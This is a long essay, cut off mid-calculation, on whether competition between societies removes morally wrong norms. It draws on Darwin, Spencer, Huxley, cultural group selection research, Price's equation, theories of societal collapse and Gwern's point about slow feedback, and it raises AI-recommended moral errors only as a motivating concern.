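# Does cultural evolution weed out bad moral norms?

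## The argument that bad norms are weeded out, stated step by step

On one view of moral history, a society that treats people badly enough will eventually break up, lose to a rival, or lose its members to a better-run neighbour, and its norms will disappear too. This can happen without anyone noticing that the norms were wrong. The societies that remain will, on average, have better norms.

The idea that bad norms are weeded out is older than the theory of cultural evolution now used to defend it. In his essay *Compensation* (1841), Ralph Waldo Emerson responded to a preacher who had told his congregation that the wicked prosper in this world and that justice must wait for the next. Emerson disagreed, writing that "Things refuse to be mismanaged long." He argued that a governor's life is not safe under a cruel government, that taxes set too high yield nothing, and that juries will not convict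 where the criminal code is bloodthirsty. Hanno Sauer, a philosopher at Utrecht, uses a slightly altered form of the line ("mismanaged for long") as the slogan of *Moral Teleology* (2023), a book arguing that social change tends towards moral improvement. Sauer explains this tendency by cultural evolution, whereas Emerson believed that the universe itself balances every wrong with a penalty.

A social norm is a shared rule of behaviour that members of a society expect each other to follow and enforce, such as who may own land, whom a widow may marry or what happens to a prisoner of war. Cultural evolution is change over time in what people learn from one another, as they pass on some practices more than others. It can happen without any change in their genes. A society's competitive success is how well it lasts, grows, wins conflicts, attracts members and finds imitators. The term is not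 moral praise, because a society can be very successful in this sense and still be a horrible place to live. One part of cultural evolution is selection between societies, in which norms spread or disappear because the societies that hold them have more or less competitive success than others. The research literature calls this cultural group selection.

"Bad" also needs clarifying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* separates two senses of "morality". In the empirical sense, it refers to things a scientist can observe and explain, such as people's moral judgements and the feelings that go with them. In the normative sense, it refers to how people ought to live, whatever their actual code is. Moral error belongs with the normative sense, because it means accepting a norm or moral conclusion that is in fact wrong, whether or not anyone notices. If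 "wrong" meant only "bad for the society's prospects", the claim that wrong norms hold societies back would be true by definition and uninteresting. Defenders of the argument therefore need some standard of right and wrong other than success, but they need not believe in moral facts that exist independently of human minds. Sauer rejects such facts and still thinks moral progress is real.

### The four premises

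The argument then runs as follows.

1. Societies differ in their norms and pass them on.
2. Norms affect which societies last, grow or find imitators.
3. Morally worse norms make societies do worse.
4. The process is fast enough, and covers enough separate societies, to remove a bad norm before it has done most of its harm.

Premise 1 is not trivial, because differences between societies would disappear if migrants always kept their old customs or if neighbouring peoples borrowed freely from each other. Selection would then have no variation to act on. Many of the differences persist because people copy those around them and punish those who don't conform. But punishment can sustain almost any norm within a group, including one that does the group no good. This is partly why the argument relies on competition between groups as a corrective.

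Premise 2 requires that norms affect a society's fate in addition to other factors such as climate, disease, terrain and luck. It doesn't have to hold for every norm. Table manners, for example, have probably never caused a state to collapse. Norms can also have this effect without anyone dying or losing a war, since people may copy a successful neighbouring society or move there.

Premises 1 and 2 have no moral content, and would be just as true in a world where the cruellest society always won. The moral direction comes entirely from premise 3, and most of the dispute is about that premise. It describes a tendency, so a single prosperous tyranny does not refute it, but it has to hold for norms in general. It could fail because much of what makes a norm wrong is the harm it does to people, while competition selects only against harms that weaken the society as a competitor. These harms may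 coincide when the victims are numerous and the society depends on their work or loyalty. But a society may be able to hurt people who are few, powerless or foreign without weakening itself, and may even gain from it. A right norm can also put a society at a disadvantage. A people that refuses to enslave its captives forgoes their labour, and if its rivals do enslave theirs, selection may work against the better norm.

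Premise 4 concerns time and the number of societies. A norm that does a society a little harm in each generation may take centuries to bring that society down, and the people who suffer under the norm in those centuries gain nothing when it eventually disappears. Selection also requires societies with different norms, because if every society holds the same mistaken norm, no rival can benefit from the mistake. If there were only one world society, no other society could replace it.

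### What the premises would establish

People draw two conclusions from this argument, and the two are easy to confuse. The weak conclusion is that bad norms tend to become rarer, and the strong one is that a norm's survival is evidence that it is right.

The two are related, as a made-up example shows. Suppose that a hundred right norms and a hundred wrong ones start out together and that no new ones appear. In any given century, a right norm has a 90 per cent chance of surviving and a wrong one has an 80 per cent chance. After one century, about 90 right norms and 80 wrong ones remain, so the weak conclusion is true. But a norm's survival is very weak evidence that it is right, because the probability that a randomly chosen norm is right has risen only from 50 per cent to about 53. After ten centuries, roughly 35 right norms and 11 wrong ones remain, and the probability is about 76 per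 cent. Survival is then real evidence, but that evidence took a thousand years to accumulate.

The odds that a surviving norm is right equal the odds one gave it beforehand, multiplied by the ratio of a right norm's chance of surviving to a wrong norm's (here 90/80, or 1.125, for each century). So anyone who accepts that right norms survive better has accepted that survival is some evidence that a norm is right. For the strong conclusion to be any use against a good argument that an old norm is wrong, the ratio must be well above one or the norm must have survived for a very long time. The ratio must also hold for the kind of norm in question. If wrong norms of some kind, such as profitable cruelties, survive better than right ones, the ratio for that kind is below one, and long survival counts against a norm of that kind.

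The premises do not support the more extreme view that a norm's rightness is nothing more than its survival. Premise 3 is that moral quality and success go together, which would be trivially true if they were the same thing.

### Selection and deliberate reform

Norms also disappear because people argue against them, protest, or change the law, and not all such cases support the argument. Suppose a parliament abolishes debt bondage. If its members acted because campaigners had convinced them that bondage is wrong, that is deliberate reform. If they acted because a neighbouring country without bondage had grown rich and they wanted the same, that is selection between societies, working through imitation. Real cases will often be mixed, since campaigners have good reason to mention the neighbour's wealth. The difference still matters, because reform depends on someone seeing that the norm is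 wrong and on others listening, while selection could in principle remove the norm even if nobody saw that it was wrong.

By this test, most of Emerson's examples are not cases of selection between societies. The rebel and the reluctant juror both act within a single country, with no rival society involved. Sauer also lists new moral insights and social movements among the causes of moral improvement, along with technological innovation and growth in group size. So even a genuine record of moral progress would not show how much of that progress selection between societies caused.

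This is why the question arises for artificial intelligence. Engineering mistakes tend to show, as when a bridge falls down, but a mistaken moral conclusion may cause no visible failure. If people accept such a conclusion mainly because AI systems recommend it, and those who might have objected rely on the same systems, argument and protest may never start. The last remaining check would be that societies acting on the mistake do badly and are replaced by others that never made it. That check is reliable only to the extent that the four premises hold for the mistake in question.

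### Darwin, Spencer and Huxley

Charles Darwin's *The Descent of Man* (second edition, 1874) contains some form of each of the first three premises. Darwin asked how courage and self-sacrifice could become common within a tribe, since the men who are always willing to come to the front in war die in larger numbers than the rest and leave fewer children. Part of his answer was that people learn that those who help others usually receive help in return, and that they love praise and dread blame. The other part was competition between tribes. Darwin argued that a high standard of morality gives an individual little or no advantage over his fellow tribesmen, but gives "an immense advantage to one tribe over another". Because tribes have always supplanted other tribes, and morality is one element in their success, he concluded that the standard of morality will tend to rise everywhere.

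Darwin thought that habits followed over many generations probably tend to become hereditary, so he did not separate learned customs from inherited dispositions as a modern theorist would. The moral qualities he had in mind here were patriotism, fidelity, obedience, courage and sympathy. All of these are valuable to the tribe's own members, and several are valuable mainly in a fight. The passage contains no reason to think that a tribe gains by treating outsiders well.

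He also thought it very difficult to judge why one tribe had succeeded and another had not, and he denied that progress is the normal condition of societies. He wrote that "civilised nations are everywhere supplanting barbarous nations", and attributed this mainly to their "arts", meaning practical skills and inventions. If that is right, the colonising powers' technology largely explains why their norms spread, and the spread of those norms is poor evidence of their moral quality.

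Darwin's caution about progress followed that of the English journalist Walter Bagehot, who had applied natural selection to nations. The strongest nations tend to prevail, Bagehot wrote in *The Use of Conflict* (1872), and "in certain marked peculiarities the strongest tend to be the best." This is close to premise 3, but it covers only some traits, which Bagehot went on to specify. He held that war fosters valour, veracity, obedience and discipline, but not humanity, charity or "a nice sense of the rights of others", and he traced the indifference to suffering in early civilisations to their warlike origins. He concluded that military competition had spread the virtues an elementary civilisation needs. It is hard to infer from this that worse norms generally tend to lose.

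Herbert Spencer, the philosopher who coined the phrase "survival of the fittest", made premise 3 more specific. His basic principle of justice was that everyone may do as he wills, provided he does not infringe the equal freedom of anyone else. People who restrain themselves in this way provoke less hostility and cooperate better, so groups of such people tend "to survive and spread" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Herbert Spencer*). But in the second volume of *The Principles of Ethics* (completed in 1893), Spencer held that the sentiment of justice regresses during war, advances during peace, and can develop fully only in a permanently peaceful state. He thought that while societies are struggling for existence, the idea of inequality dominates their notion of justice, because conquerors come to think that whatever serves their interest is what ought to be. This is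 a problem for anyone who wants competition between societies to improve their norms, since war is one of the main ways societies compete.

Another difficulty is that people who agree about which societies prosper can still disagree about premise 3, because they disagree about which norms are worse. Spencer, for example, believed that justice had advanced in Britain during some forty years of peace and had since declined. He included "gratis novel-reading" at other people's expense (presumably free public libraries) among the symptoms of decline. Many readers would consider it an improvement.

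The best-known reply came from Thomas Henry Huxley, a biologist famous for publicly defending Darwin. In his 1893 lecture *Evolution and Ethics*, Huxley accepted that the moral sentiments had evolved, but pointed out that the immoral ones had too, so the thief follows nature as much as the philanthropist does. He also blamed much confusion on the word "fittest", which sounds like "best" but only means best adapted to the conditions. If the northern hemisphere cooled again, the fittest plants might be lichens and diatoms. He concluded that social progress means checking the struggle for existence at every step and replacing it with an "ethical process" that favours the ethically best. Andrew Seth, reviewing the lecture in *Man's Place in the Cosmos* (1893), thought this sounded rather like a recantation from such a prominent champion of evolution.

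Huxley's reply damages some parts of the argument more than others. When he wrote that virtue is opposed to whatever brings success in the struggle for existence, he was thinking mainly of individuals who push their competitors aside. Darwin had already granted that virtue can handicap the individual, but he held that self-restraint among members gives a tribe an advantage. According to the encyclopedia's entry on Spencer, he answered Huxley by insisting that "fittest" and "best" are not equivalent, so even the writer most often accused of treating survival as proof of merit did not think that survival makes a thing right. The point about lichens, however, applies to societies as much as to plants, because which norms win depends on the conditions in which they compete. A norm that prevails among raiding tribes may lose among trading cities, and neither result shows which norm is morally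 better.

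## How norms spread or vanish through competition between societies

One can test premises 1 and 2 without deciding which norms are good. They require that neighbouring societies have different norms, that these differences last for generations, and that they affect which societies do well. *Cultural group selection plays an essential role in explaining human cooperation* (Richerson 2016) makes the fullest case that these conditions hold. Peter Richerson, who studies cultural evolution at the University of California, Davis, wrote it with a large team of colleagues, and *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published it with 27 commentaries, several of them hostile.

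### Five ways a society can lose its norms

A society may break up when a quarrel splits it or food runs short. Its families scatter among the neighbours and their children grow up with the neighbours' customs, so their norms disappear even though the people survive. Richerson and his co-authors describe similar absorption among the Comanche of the southern Great Plains, where captives and their children became Comanche within one or two generations. But absorption removes a norm only if the newcomers give it up, so a norm can long outlive the society that first held it. Jewish communities, for example, kept their law for many centuries after losing their state.

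Conquest changes norms when differences in norms affect who wins and winning affects whose norms spread. The Turkana, cattle herders in northern Kenya, show how a norm can affect who wins. They have no central command, yet an average raid on a neighbouring people brings together 315 men, most of whom are not close relatives. A norm against cowardice holds the party together, and a man's local group punishes him if he breaks it. Turkana raiders approve of taking animals from other peoples but strongly disapprove of taking them from other Turkana. Violence among the Turkana accounts for about 1 per cent of deaths among their men, and raids between peoples for 50 per cent. So the norms that help a people win these conflicts can include keeping peace among themselves and stealing from outsiders.

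The best-known case of norms deciding a conquest is the Nuer's expansion into Dinka land in the nineteenth century. Both peoples herded cattle in what is now South Sudan, on similar land and with similar tools. The anthropologist Raymond Kelly argued in *The Nuer Conquest* (1985) that the Nuer expected a groom's family to give more cattle at a marriage than the Dinka did, which gave them a reason to keep larger herds and seize more pasture. The Nuer roughly quadrupled their territory and absorbed many of the Dinka they defeated. Bell, Richerson and McElreath (2009), in *Culture rather than genes provides greater scope*, also wrote that differences in marriage institutions allowed the Nuer to raise larger fighting forces. Faria and Campos (2021), in *Social Evolution as Moral Truth Tracking in Natural Law*, take the case as evidence that cultural and moral differences between otherwise similar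 peoples can decide which one expands.

If this account of the expansion is right, it is good evidence for premise 2. It does not support premise 3. On this account, the Dinka lost land because they asked for fewer cattle at weddings, which is, as far as anyone can tell, morally no worse than asking for more. Other Nuer customs also spread, including some that played no part in their success.

War can also favour norms that most readers would approve of. Richerson's team cites the political scientists Dan Reiter and Allan Stam (2002), who found that democracies have been more likely than autocracies to win wars. Democratic leaders seem to choose their wars more carefully, and their soldiers seem to fight more effectively.

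A society can also shrink relative to others without fighting anyone, if its members have fewer children or keep fewer of them in the group. In one of the commentaries, Nesse gives the example of the Shakers, an American religious community that had 6,000 members in the mid-nineteenth century. Their norm of celibacy and the departure of members have reduced them to one small community. The Shakers also gave women an equal share in leadership and refused to fight in wars, and those norms declined along with the membership. Births can matter more than persuasion in less unusual groups too. Michael Hout and colleagues (2001) studied how American Protestant churches grew and shrank during the twentieth century and found that differences in birth rates explained most of the change, while conversions explained much less.

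People can also leave one society for another. The economists Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach (2006) simulated this in a laboratory game that 84 students played for thirty rounds. At the start of each round, every player chose one of two groups. Members of both groups received tokens and decided how many to put into a common pot, which the experimenters enlarged and shared out equally, whatever each member had paid in. A player therefore earned most by keeping his own tokens while everyone else contributed. Members of one group, but not the other, could then pay to fine each other.

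Only about a third of the players began in the group with fines. By the last round, more than nine in ten had joined it and were contributing almost everything they had, while contributions in the other group had fallen to nearly nothing. The players moved to the group whose norm worked, but they could leave in any round for free. A serf or a slave can't do that, and a poor family often can't either. Migration therefore puts much less pressure on a society when the people it mistreats can't leave.

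Finally, a society may copy a more successful neighbour. More than 80 cities, many of them far to the east in Poland and beyond, adopted the laws of Magdeburg, a medieval trading town on the Elbe. The laws covered matters such as courts, town councils, trade and inheritance. Magdeburg didn't conquer these places. Often a prince or landlord granted the law to a town to attract settlers and merchants, so it spread through both imitation and competition for migrants. The people who chose to copy it were usually rulers who wanted revenue, and this will have influenced which rules seemed worth copying.

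### Why neighbouring societies stay different

Each of these routes tends to make societies more alike, and so does ordinary migration. Suppose 80 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of another hold a norm, and in every generation a tenth of each group moves to the other and keeps its old customs. The gap between the groups shrinks from 60 percentage points to 48 after one generation and to about 6 after ten.

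Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2002), in *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation*, explain that most biologists think selection between groups has little effect on genes because migrants bring their genes with them and pass them on unchanged. Migrants may drop their customs, however, and their children may never learn them. The paper also notes that peoples who live in the same environment and use the same technology often have quite different institutions.

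Societies' customs also stay different for reasons other than the pressure to conform. People prefer to learn from those who share their accent, dress or religion, which limits the influence of outsiders. Institutions are also hard to copy, because a visitor seldom sees all the rules working together and one person cannot try out a court system alone. Magdeburg's law spread unusually well partly because it was written down and the towns that adopted it could send difficult cases back to Magdeburg for a ruling.

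Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson's 1992 paper *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups* uses a mathematical model to show that punishment can sustain almost any norm. In the model, some people punish anyone who breaks a rule and anyone who fails to punish a rule-breaker. Once such people are common, even a rule that is very harmful to those who obey it becomes stable.

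As a simplified example, suppose that obeying a rule does a villager 10 units of harm a year, and that each punisher in the village does 1 unit of harm to anyone who disobeys. Villagers are better off obeying if there are more than 10 punishers and disobeying if there are fewer. A village with 40 punishers will therefore keep the rule and a village with 3 will lose it, even if a few people arrive or die. The calculation is the same whether the rule is to help dig an irrigation ditch or to bind one's daughters' feet. Punishers also lose little by enforcing a rule that everyone obeys, because there is hardly anyone to punish.

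Two villages in the same valley can settle into different norms through some accident of history. If the village that requires people to dig ditches feeds more children or attracts more families, its rule may spread. On this theory, selection between societies acts on norms that punishment within each society already keeps stable.

Experiments provide evidence that people do enforce harmful rules. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter (2008) ran a similar game, with a common pot and fines, in 16 societies. In some places players fined those who contributed little, and cooperation was high. In others they also fined those who contributed a lot, and cooperation was low.

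Theorists disagree about how easily such differences last. Laurent Lehmann, Marcus Feldman and colleagues built models in which cultural learning can make it harder for cooperation to evolve. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich replied in *Rapid cultural adaptation can facilitate the evolution of large-scale cooperation* (2011) that fast cultural change creates differences between groups when several stable states are possible. The two sides make different assumptions about speed. Groups stay different if learning and punishment bring newcomers into line faster than migration mixes the groups, and blend if migration is faster.

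### Weighing competition against change within societies

A norm can lose ground inside every society that holds it and still gain ground overall, provided that those societies grow fast enough. George Price, an American who took up population genetics in London, published an equation in 1970 that adds up the two effects:

W × ΔP = Cov(w, p) + E(w × Δp)

Here p is the share of a group's members who hold the norm, Δp is the change in that share, and w is the factor by which the group grows. W is the average growth factor, and ΔP is the change in the norm's share of the whole population. The covariance, Cov(w, p), measures selection between groups and is positive when groups where the norm is more common grow faster. The last term, the average of w × Δp across groups, measures the effect of changes within them.

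In a simple example, two groups start at equal size. In one, 0.8 of the members hold the norm and the group grows by a factor of 1.2. In the other, 0.2 hold it and the group stays the same size (a factor of 1.0). The norm's overall share is 0.5 and the average growth factor is 1.1. The covariance between growth factor and share is the average of growth factor times share, (0.96 + 0.20)/2 = 0.58, minus the product of the two averages, 1.1 × 0.5 = 0.55, which gives 0.03 in the norm's favour.

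Now suppose that following the norm is a burden, so people give it up and its share falls by 0.05 inside each group. The last term is then (1.2 × −0.05 + 1.0 × −0.05)/2 = −0.055. Adding the two terms gives −0.025, and dividing by 1.1 gives a change of about −0.023. The norm's overall share falls from 0.500 to 0.477, even though the group with more of it grew by a fifth and the other didn't grow. If punishment stops people from giving the norm up, the last term is zero and, with the same growth rates, the share rises to 0.527. The same arithmetic applies to any norm that helps a group grow, including one that does so by robbing its neighbours.

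Much depends on how different the groups are to begin with. Suppose the shares were 0.55 and 0.45, and growth depended on the norm as strongly as before. The growth factors would be about 1.117 and 1.083, and the covariance would drop from 0.03 to about 0.0008. A loss of less than one member in a thousand inside each group would cancel it.

Researchers summarise such differences with F<sub>ST</sub>, the fraction of the variation in a trait that lies between groups. It is 0 if the groups are identical in that trait, and 1 if everyone agrees within each group but the groups disagree completely. In the two examples it is 0.36 and 0.01. Rearranging Price's equation shows that a norm that disadvantages the individual can spread only if the benefit to the group, divided by the loss to the individual, exceeds (1 − F<sub>ST</sub>)/F<sub>ST</sub>. The benefit must be more than 99 times the loss when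 F<sub>ST</sub> is 0.01, more than 9 times when it is 0.1, and more than about 1.8 times when it is 0.36.

### How different neighbouring societies are

Bell and colleagues used this condition to compare culture with genes. They took cultural differences from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs, and genetic differences from an earlier worldwide study of human populations. Between neighbouring groups, which are the most likely to compete, cultural F<sub>ST</sub> was roughly ten times genetic F<sub>ST</sub>. They also thought their cultural figures were probably too low.

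Richerson and his co-authors later calculated the number for a wider range of surveys, many of them about moral questions. It was 0.59 between Saudi Arabia and Lebanon for opinions on a woman's right to work outside the home. In a poll from the US state of Georgia, it was 0.15 between Republicans and Democrats for opinions on detaining and torturing suspected terrorists, but only 0.008 for opinions on spending on AIDS in Africa. Almost all the values were above 0.01. By these figures, groups disagree about moral questions more than enough for selection to act on the differences.

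But survey opinions are not the same as norms that people live by. Mace and Silva object that none of these questions measures cooperative behaviour. They add that we can learn little from a difference between countries over abortion, for example, unless the countries have had time to win or lose because of it.

Lamba's results are harder to reconcile with the theory. She and Ruth Mace had the Pahari Korwa, a people of rural India, play games for real money in up to 21 of their villages. They also measured how much salt villagers took when they could have left it for others. Behaviour varied a great deal between villages of this one people, and part of the variation was associated with population size, age and sex. People took more salt in larger villages. In a separate study of 14 villages, Lamba found little sign that players copied one another's cooperation. If generosity depends on such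 local conditions, it may change as a village changes, and selection would have no lasting differences between villages to act on.

Her evidence counts against the idea that each people has its own inherited level of generosity. It counts less against differences between groups in marriage rules, religion or government, which work only if a group's members largely share them. Mace and Silva, who doubt much of the article, name these as the most promising places to look for selection between groups. Premise 1 seems to hold for norms of this sort, and they include many of history's gravest wrongs, such as slavery and caste, which were legal and religious institutions.

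### The dispute over how much competition explains

Other critics accepted that societies differ and compete, but thought Richerson's team had claimed too much. Tooby and Cosmides (2016), two founders of evolutionary psychology, noted that the article's title gives selection between groups an "essential role", but the team concluded only that the evidence justifies taking the hypothesis seriously. Richerson's team also conceded that nobody had yet accurately measured the strength of any of the routes.

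Barclay and Krupp argue that the article does not establish selection between groups for even a single trait. They use an old example from biology, in which a herd of fast deer is also a fast herd, but survives because each deer can run. In the same way, a society of thrifty people may prosper merely because thrift benefits each of them, and others may take up thrift for that reason. To demonstrate selection between societies, a researcher would have to show that people learn a particular norm from each other and that it causes the success of the group as a whole. Amir, Jordan and Rand add that individual imitation can produce institutions too. Even selfish people will vote for a rule that forces everybody to contribute, because each of them ends up better off.

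When people copy whatever benefits them individually, a moral norm can spread even if it harms others. A landowner who sees his neighbour grow rich on forced labour has a reason to copy him, even if this harms the country in the long run. Competition between societies could correct this only if the damage to the whole society were large enough to outweigh the landowners' gain.

Morin thinks the theory combines processes that have little in common. When one people outbreeds or destroys another, individuals hardly choose the outcome, and a norm of self-sacrifice can spread. When people move abroad or copy a foreign institution, they generally do so because they expect to be better off. A country can adopt another's form of lawsuit without allying with it or defeating anyone. He concludes that evidence for one process is not evidence for the others. The objection also affects premise 3, since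 a norm that spreads because people choose to live under it has something in its favour that a norm spread by massacre lacks.

Losing societies also adopt only some of the winner's traits. One of the commentaries discusses religious syncretism, in which people blend the beliefs and rituals of different religions. Converts may accept a conqueror's god but keep their own festivals. Similarly, a defeated state may buy the victor's rifles without changing its own laws. An unjust norm that had nothing to do with the defeat can therefore survive. Even one that contributed to the defeat can survive if the rulers find an easier remedy than changing it.

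More successful societies also do not always prevail over their neighbours. Acedo-Carmona and Gomila did fieldwork in northern Ghana and in Oaxaca, Mexico, where several peoples have long lived side by side. Some are better off than others, yet they remain distinct because people rarely give up their own culture for a more advantageous one. A defender of the theory could answer that selection takes time, or that each people has its own way of making a living. Both answers may be true, but they make it harder to say what evidence would count against the theory.

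Richerson's team answered the commentators in *Cultural group selection follows Darwin's classic syllogism for the operation of selection*. They restated their case as an inference that selection between groups will operate where conditions like premises 1 and 2 hold. The inference is sound, and the Nuer, the Shakers and the cities that copied Magdeburg make it hard to believe the conditions are never met. But the inference doesn't show how strong the selection is or which norms it affects.

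In *When will a Darwinian approach be useful for the study of society?* (2017), the political theorist Samuel Bagg accepts that the logic of natural selection probably applies to human culture, but he denies that historians can learn much from this alone about why people follow one practice and not another. Biologists, he notes, do not assume that every trait is useful, because a trait that makes no difference to survival can persist by chance. The same is true of customs. Someone who claims that competition preserved a norm, or is bound to remove it, still has to find out whether the norm affected how the society fared.

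## What a society's failure can show about its norms

Premise 2 is that norms affect which societies last, grow or get copied. Showing that a particular norm brought down a particular society is much harder, because a failing society has thousands of norms and usually faces drought, debt or enemies as well.

### What collapse ends and what outlives it

Collapse is the rapid loss of a society's political order and complexity. Tax collectors stop coming, courts stop sitting and cities empty. In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), Luke Kemp, who studies extreme global risks at the University of Cambridge, defines it as the fragmentation of systems of power, along with losses in hierarchy, population density and the energy a society captures. A society can collapse in this way while its people keep the same moral norms, including those about how to treat slaves or daughters.

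The last western Roman emperor lost his throne in 476, but slavery continued in the kingdoms that replaced the empire, as did the Church, the Latin language and much of Roman law.

Collapse can even be good for ordinary people. *The Cost of Greatness* (2025), Crawford Kilian's review of Kemp's *Goliath's Curse*, reports Kemp's view that people ate better and grew taller after western Rome fell. Kemp also thinks Somalia was better off without its dictatorship, according to Kirkus Reviews' notice of the book. *The people's history of collapse*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that historians usually depend on the records of emperors, nobles and the literate, who had the most to lose from a collapse. If Kemp is right about Rome, the empire was bad for many of its subjects, but the evidence for this comes from their skeletons and would be just as strong if the empire had never fallen.

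### Four explanations of collapse

Whether a collapse counts against a society's norms depends on what caused it. The anthropologist Joseph Tainter argued in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988) that societies solve their problems by becoming more complex, adding officials, soldiers, canals and schools. The early additions bring large benefits, but later ones take as many resources and achieve less, as when a tenth canal reaches only poor soil. A reader's review on the blog Astral Codex Ten, *Your Book Review*, summarizes collapse in this theory as a response to declining marginal returns on investment in complexity. Eventually people get so little for their taxes that they have no reason to save the system from an invasion or a run of bad harvests. If this is right, collapse isn't evidence about the quality of a society's moral norms, because a fair society and a cruel one would both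 face falling returns, and each step may have been sensible when the rulers took it.

Only some environmental explanations of a society's failure imply that its norms were at fault. In *Guns, Germs and Steel* (1997), as the Australian Book Review's *Our David?* (2026) summarises it, Jared Diamond traced the differing fortunes of societies to their natural surroundings, which influenced the customs and tools they developed. On that view, norms may have spread because the people who held them lived in a good place for farming. Diamond's later book *Collapse* (2005) gives more weight to choice. He includes the damage people do to their own land and the way they respond to trouble among the causes of collapse, along with climate, hostile neighbours and lost trade. On this second view, some norms could be at fault, though mainly norms about using land, wood and water.

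Climate can also ruin a society whose norms were no worse than anyone else's. *Consequences of climate-driven relocation in the Prehispanic US Southwest* describes a famine after which a whole society moved away. The residents of Cowboy Wash left most of their belongings behind. At Castle Rock Pueblo, at least 40 people died in the battle that ended the village. The famine is evidence against these people's norms only if different norms would have fed them.

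Ruling out climate as the cause of a collapse doesn't identify the norm responsible either. *Unbalanced social–ecological acceleration led to state formation failure in early medieval Poland* examines the state of the Piast dynasty, which rose by exchanging slaves for silver. The researchers rule out climate as a cause of the state's collapse and point to the gap between its resources and its ambitions, since it pursued large-scale expansion from an inner core of only 15,000 to 30,000 people. This may well be the right explanation, but it doesn't show whether the slave trade weakened the state or kept it going for longer.

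In *Why Nations Fail* (2012), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson come closer to judging norms. They contrast inclusive institutions, which let most people own property, trade and take part in politics, with extractive ones, which let a small elite take what others produce. An extractive state's economy can grow for a time. But its elite tends to block inventions and newcomers that threaten its position, and rivals fight over the state because controlling it is so profitable.

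One of their examples is medieval Venice, where young merchants without capital could grow rich through partnerships with wealthy investors. The established families then closed the ruling council to new members and later pushed newcomers out of trade, and the city declined. These unfair rules damaged Venice by excluding many productive people, so the theory gives little reason to expect that a cruelty that doesn't harm the economy will cause a state to fail.

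Kemp's own explanation is the closest to premise 3. He calls a society a "Goliath" if an elite dominates it by controlling decisions, resources, violence and information. Three things made such domination possible: crops like grain that are easy to seize and store, weapons that a few people could monopolise, and land that farmers could not easily leave. According to Open Forum's *Goliath's curse*, Kemp sees wealth inequality as a prime driver of collapse, because the elite keeps taking more until the society is too fragile to withstand its next crisis. If most collapses happen this way, a society's collapse comes close to showing that domination was at fault.

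Reviewers of *Goliath's Curse* admired its range but doubted parts of its thesis. Stephen Riggins, an emeritus professor at Memorial University of Newfoundland who reviewed it for Peace Magazine (2026), thought Kemp "surely" exaggerates the harm done by inequality. He also wondered whether one theory can explain both sudden collapses, which are rare, and slow disintegration. Another reviewer, quoted on Book Marks, noted that Kemp concedes the first section contains a lot of educated guesswork, and found that the thesis later "begins to fray badly".

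Nearly every large state before modern times was very unequal, so inequality alone can't explain why one fell in a given century while its neighbour lasted. To support the theory, Kemp needs to show that more unequal states fell sooner than otherwise similar states that were less unequal.

### Gwern's slow test

Suppose that bad norms do often contribute to collapse. Collapse may still be too crude a test to separate them from all the other norms a society holds. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, explains why in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*. (Reinforcement learning means training a computer program by rewarding it for good results.)

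Gwern's essay is about systems in which a slow test checks faster judgements. A firm's managers can judge their decisions within days, using measures such as the number of daily users, but they may be badly wrong. The market's test takes years and is much harder to cheat, because a firm that keeps losing money eventually goes bankrupt. Death is the slow test for animals. The slow test is a backstop that limits how far the fast judgement can go wrong. In a society, custom, law and moral argument would be the fast judgement, and survival would be the slow test. This test measures competitive success, so it can correct a society's morals only where moral mistakes also make the society less competitive.

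Gwern quotes the historian Thomas Carlyle, who thought bankruptcy "ever righteous on the great scale" because it eventually sweeps away every false and unjust arrangement. Carlyle also saw that such an arrangement can last a very long time while there is money to sustain it, and that the burden usually falls on the poorest.

The slow test yields little information. A firm makes millions or billions of decisions and then either turns a profit or goes bankrupt. Gwern calls this one bit of feedback for all those decisions. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely. If the firm fails, its owners can't tell from the failure alone whether they hired the wrong accountant, put the headquarters in the wrong city or had bad luck.

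A program that learned to play the video game Pong shows how much practice learning from such a poor signal takes. In the method Gwern quotes from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the program plays 100 games of 200 moves each. If it wins 12 of them, the method labels all 2,400 moves in those games as good and all 17,600 moves in the lost games as bad. Many of these labels are wrong, since a player can make an excellent move and still lose. On average, good moves are labeled good more often than bad moves are, but Karpathy's program needed roughly 200,000 games to become slightly better than its opponent.

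Selection between societies assigns credit just as roughly. When a society succeeds, it also spreads hitchhiking norms, which are norms that didn't contribute to its success. The British wrote a law against sex between men into the Indian Penal Code of 1860 and introduced similar laws in many other colonies. Britain ruled these places because of its ships, industry and money, not because of the ban. Several of the countries kept the law long after independence. Good norms can also disappear for reasons unrelated to their merits. The Shakers practised equality between men and women, but the practice dwindled along with their community because its members had no children. There have been far too few societies for such accidents to average out, as they do over 200,000 games.

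Gwern also doubts that cultures copy themselves faithfully enough to evolve. Firms differ, and the market selects among them, but a successful firm can't reproduce itself. A new company it sets up often lacks whatever made the old one good. He thinks cultures have a similar problem. They rarely die out, their survival has little to do with any one of their thousands of practices, and fads, inventions and neighbours keep changing them. The little selection that occurs mostly removes new errors and leaves no room for steady improvement.

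He makes an exception for farming, where results arrive regularly, matter a lot and have fairly clear causes. Traditional medicine has no such feedback, and in his view hardly any of it works. Moral norms look more like medicine in this respect. The effects of a marriage rule, for example, may take decades to appear, and by then they are mixed up with the effects of everything else.

But the objection about copying is weaker for norms that people enforce or write down, such as Magdeburg's law. The lack of information is the more serious problem, because it remains even when people copy norms perfectly.

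### How much the fates of societies could reveal

A calculation with assumed numbers shows how serious the problem is. Suppose there are 200 independent societies, and each has a 10 per cent chance of failing in a given century. That rate is plausible. Riggins, citing Kemp's book, reports that 50 of the 202 states existing in 1816 have disappeared, 35 of them violently. The 50 disappearances work out at about 13 per cent a century.

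The less likely an outcome was, the more information it carries. In bits, the amount is the base-2 logarithm of one divided by the outcome's probability. A failure that had a 10 per cent chance of happening carries 3.32 bits, and a survival that had a 90 per cent chance carries only 0.15. On average, then, the fate of one society carries

0.1 × 3.32 + 0.9 × 0.15 ≈ 0.47 bits

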